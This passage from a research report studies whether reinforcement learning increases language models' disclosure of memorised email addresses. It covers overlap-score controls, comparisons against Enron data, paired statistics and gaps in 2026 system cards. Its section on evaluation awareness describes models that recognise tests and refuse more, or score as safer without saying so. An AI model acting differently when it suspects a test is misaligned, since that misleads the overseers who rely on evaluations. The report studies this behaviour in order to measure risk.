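In the first row, the prompt contains all 14 characters of the local part but only two consecutive letters of the domain ("al"), so the score is (14 + 2)/21 ≈ 0.76. A model could produce this address without having seen it, but would be very unlikely to produce "mlq27" that way.

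To control for cues, researchers choose a threshold $\tau$ and calculate the hit rate only for targets with a score below it.

#### What remains without cues

Luo and colleagues applied this method to three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. The models' training corpus is public, so the researchers could check which addresses it contained. They took names, email addresses and phone numbers from its text in 32 languages.

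Given the 100 tokens that came before an address in the corpus, the largest model reproduced 527 addresses, or 1.08%. The average overlap was 0.90 for these addresses and 0.50 for those it missed. The model reproduced almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5.

When the prompt gave only a person's name, or a name and phone number, the same model produced the correct email address in 0.06% of cases, or 172 times. Of these correct addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, and their local parts (the text before the @) had an average overlap score of 0.95 with the prompt. No correct address had an overlap score below 0.36.

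Luo and colleagues also tested 16,826 records whose addresses were not in the training data. The hit rate rose with overlap in almost the same way as it did for addresses the models had seen. This is their strongest evidence for guessing, because the models could not have memorised these addresses.

Filtering with an overlap score threshold of 0.5 would exclude many short addresses that are hard to guess. Every targeted Enron prompt names the company, so the domain always overlaps completely. If a fifth of the local part also overlaps, the score falls below 0.5 only when the local part has at least nine characters. Scoring the local part alone would be better.

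An address with a low score can still be easy to guess. If Norvale used initials, the local part "ml" would overlap by only half, but anyone who knew the convention could work it out. Researchers should therefore combine the score with rules for common patterns and with decoys that follow the same conventions.

#### Whether the result conflicts with the Enron test

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhang and Mireshghallah |
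|---|---|---|
| Main models | Pretrained, 0.56 to 13 billion parameters | Instruct, 8 to 671 billion parameters |
| Targets | People named on web pages in 32 languages | 200 Enron employees |
| Answers per prompt | One, always taking the most likely next token | Ten random samples, for each of five phrasings |
| Guessable addresses | Controlled by overlap score | Removed if one of six rules produced them |
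| Further training | None | RL on factual questions |

The results mostly don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. Luo and colleagues measured what small pretrained models disclose in a single attempt, and left the effects of later training to future work. A model that doesn't disclose an address in a single attempt could still produce it in one of 50 random samples, especially after RL had made that address more likely.

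They also tested GPT-J-6B, an older open model, on Enron data. Given the preceding text, it reproduced 333 email addresses (0.95%). The average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Given only names, it produced 28 correct addresses, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. Before RL, Qwen3-8B likewise disclosed almost nothing, giving the address of one person out of 200.

How far the finding extends is disputed. Luo and colleagues conclude that leaks of personal data are rare in practice once researchers control for cues. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the email addresses of 31 of 200 people before any RL, even though the simplest patterns had already been removed. It is about 50 times as large as the largest model Luo and colleagues tested, and it had many more attempts. Measuring how much the local part of each of the 200 addresses overlaps with the prompt would show how many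 of the model's correct answers the prompts made easy.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in the reasoning trace and acting on that recognition. Mentions are easy to count, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

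RLVR can make such mentions of tests more common. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 reasoning model, they were rare after pretraining, became common with SFT, fell sharply with preference tuning and rose again during RLVR, by about half on average across five sets of harmful requests. Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RLVR than Olmo 3 on the same data, mentions tests roughly twice as often. When only some responses to a prompt mentioned a test, the model refused more often in those responses than in the others. This difference generally grew during RLVR, though it varied a lot between checkpoints.

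A steady refusal rate on tests could hide a real decline if, after RL, the model refuses less in ordinary use but suspects a test more often and refuses because of it. The evidence on whether these suspicions cause refusals is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little causal effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test.

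Responses that openly mention a test probably distort the measured refusal rate only slightly. In Aranguri and Bloom's work, about 3–6% of responses mentioned a test, and these were refusals 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. Even at the top of both ranges, the overall refusal rate would rise by about one point (6% of 18). Models that recognize a test without saying so could distort the rate more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes models that, after training on documents about how evaluations work, scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

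This problem is unlikely to explain the Enron result, because additional refusals would lower measured disclosure, but they could have made the increase look smaller than it was. Requests for addresses from a corpus that researchers have used for two decades might well look like a test. Researchers could compare these direct requests with ordinary tasks that need the same information, such as drafting a message to a named employee and filling in the address. If the model refuses only the direct requests, a test based on them will underestimate the risk.

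### Comparison arms

A before-and-after test of one model shows that something changed during training, but not which part of the training caused the change. To find out, researchers need several versions of the same starting model:

| Version | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Starting model, tested repeatedly | How much do scores vary without any training? |
| SFT on the factual questions | Is RL necessary? |
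| RL on the factual questions | How large is the effect? |
| RL on mathematics | Does the subject of the training matter? |
| RL on the factual questions with random rewards | Does the reward have to depend on correctness? |

The version with RL on mathematics matters most for ordinary reasoning models, because it would be the first to measure directly whether such training changes the disclosure of private data.

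Apart from the factor under study, the versions should be as similar as possible, with the same number of updates, the same trainable weights and, where the methods allow it, the same learning rate. Measuring how far each version has moved from the starting model would also help, because a mathematics run that hardly changed the weights would be weak evidence about the effects of training on mathematics. For SFT, researchers could train one version on reference answers and another on the model's own correct answers, since these had different effects on forgetting and recall.

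One way to create random rewards is to score the answers normally, then shuffle the scores within each group. The advantages in a group stay the same size, but they no longer favour correct answers. The run should make only one update per batch, because otherwise clipping could favour answers that were already likely under the model.

The pattern across versions would then narrow down the cause:

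- If recall of addresses rises equally after RL on facts and RL on mathematics, the subject probably matters little.
- If it rises only after RL on facts, practice in recalling facts is the more likely cause.
- If it also rises with random rewards, the updates themselves have an effect, perhaps by weakening the model's instruction tuning.
- If SFT raises it as much as RL does, the risk is not specific to RL.

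Researchers have to compare the gains with each other as well as with zero. Suppose RL on facts raises recall by 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.17, and RL on mathematics raises it by 0.05, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.12. The difference between the gains is 0.05, with a margin of about 0.10 if the two estimates are independent. Researchers therefore can't conclude that the two kinds of training differ, or that mathematics is harmless, even though only the first interval excludes zero.

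### What 200 people can show

The published Enron counts are enough to calculate rough confidence intervals. If the results before and after training came from separate groups of $n$ people, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

For DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 31/200 to 74/200, a difference of 0.215. The standard error is about 0.043, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 0.084.

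| Model | People before and after | Difference in recall | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0.045 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 → 27 | 0.085 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 0.215 | 0.13 to 0.30 |

All three intervals exclude zero, although the approximation is poor for counts as low as one. DeepSeek-V3.1's gain is 0.13 larger than the middle model's, with a margin of error of 0.10. The gains for the two Qwen models differ by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.06, so we cannot conclude that the effect grew between those two sizes.

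#### Comparing the same people

The test actually probed the same 200 people both times, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. Only people whose result changed matter for the difference. If training newly exposes $b$ people and stops the disclosure of $c$ others, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The totals for DeepSeek-V3.1 show that $b-c$ is 43, but they don't give $b$ or $c$ separately. The interval depends on them:

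- If the model still gave all 31 original addresses and 43 new ones, the interval is 0.16 to 0.27.
- If it lost 5 and gained 48, the interval is 0.15 to 0.28.
- If it lost all 31 and gained 74, the interval is 0.12 to 0.31.

The result is therefore more precise when a model mostly keeps disclosing the same addresses. Paired data also show who became exposed, which matters to those people even when the total hardly changes. Zhang and Mireshghallah had good reason to withhold the names, but they could publish $b$ and $c$ without exposing anyone.

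Pairing greatly reduces the number of people needed to detect a small difference. A study with separate groups would need about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 20% to 25%. If the study tests the same people both times and the result changes for only 10% of them, about 310 are enough. The difference between RL on facts and RL on mathematics may well be this small, so 200 targets may be too few.

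#### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training, because each Enron model was trained only once. Suppose three runs raise recall by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The average is 0.20, but with so few runs the 95% interval extends from about 0.08 to 0.32. Adding runs would narrow it much more than adding people.

#### Zero decoys and a steady benchmark

None of the 100 decoys produced a match, but the true rate may not be zero. If it were 3%, 100 independent trials would still produce no matches about 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore about 3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of decoys, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 decoys. A 3% rate would produce about six matches among 200 targets, too few to account for the 43 additional people.

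The precision of free recall is similarly uncertain. It hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the margin of error is about 12 points, so the result rules out a large increase in invented addresses but not a moderate one.

The check for general damage used 60 MMLU questions. At 85% accuracy, the margin for a single score is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{60}}\approx0.09$$

or nine points. To reduce it to two points, researchers would need about 1,200 questions. That would be cheap, because each answer in this check was at most eight tokens long.

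#### Choosing the best checkpoint

As in the Enron test, reporting the checkpoint with the highest recall inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Researchers can avoid this by using the last checkpoint, or by using half of the targets to choose a checkpoint and reporting recall on the other half. They should apply the same rule to every version of the model. If the version trained with random rewards also shows a large gain at its best checkpoint, selection may explain much of the effect.

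### A minimum standard for reports

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for papers that claim RLVR improved a model's reasoning. With small changes, most of it also applies to testing for changes in disclosure.

| Requirement for reasoning | Equivalent for disclosure |
|---|---|
| The same sampling budget for both models, and a curve of accuracy against the number of samples | The same budget, and a curve of recall against the number of samples |
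| At least three seeds, with intervals or standard deviations | At least three training runs of each version, with intervals that reflect both people and runs |
| The share of unattempted questions, accuracy on shared questions, and calibration | Safety refusals and abstentions, accuracy for people whose address both models attempted, and calibration |
| A stress test if a language model judges the answers | The same test if a language model sorts refusals, abstentions and evasions |
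| A check for contamination, and a clean test set | A check that the targets were in the pretraining data but not in the RL data, and a set of people the model has never seen |

Evaluators often need a judge to distinguish a polite refusal from an admission of ignorance, though not to match an email address. They can stress-test the judge by scoring the same responses with several versions of its instructions and reporting how much the scores differ.

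A disclosure test needs targets that were in the model's pretraining data, because otherwise the model has nothing to disclose. In a mathematics test, such contamination spoils the result, because the model should solve problems it hasn't seen. Researchers can check directly whether the targets are in the pretraining data for models whose training data is public, such as Olmo, but they have to infer it for Qwen and DeepSeek.

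The test needs to include unseen people because models can often complete text they have not memorised, and without a control these completions are easy to mistake for memorised text. Tu and colleagues used SimpleQA as a control, showing models the first 80% of each question. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly, and a Llama model completed 19.9%.

The full set of comparisons is feasible for a research group. Zhang and Mireshghallah used about 210 GPU-hours to train all three of their models. Four trained versions with three runs each would take roughly twelve times as much compute, or about 2,500 GPU-hours, if the runs were similar in length. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for their standardised mathematics evaluations alone.

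### What developers report

AI companies are in the best position to run these tests, since they know what is in the training data and have the checkpoints from before and after RL. They publish the results of safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. The summaries and stated scope of several 2026 cards do not mention the extraction of memorised data:

- Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, lists dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment, the welfare of the model and users' experiences.
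- xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and capabilities with both civilian and military or harmful uses.
- The main safety topics in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include disallowed content, mental health conversations, jailbreaks and prompt injection.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company filtered the training data to reduce personal information. Its overview of the safety results covers cybersecurity, robustness, alignment and monitoring, and it acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests can show.

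None of these cards' summaries reports a comparison of memorised data before and after RL, though the cards are long and their details could include one. Filtering does not answer the question either, because it reduces how much personal information a model can memorise without showing how much of the rest someone could extract.

Google has published more on memorisation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports how often the models reproduce their training data exactly or approximately, and whether an automatic detector found personal information in the reproduced text. The detector found none for the Gemini 2 models, which the report describes as a rate below the test's detection limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a similar audit.

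These audits compare different models, so they don't show the effect of RL on any one model. They also cover personal information only in text that the models reproduce from training passages, while the Enron test used direct requests for a named person's address. Google could start by running its existing audit on checkpoints from before and after RL, then add direct requests for the same information.
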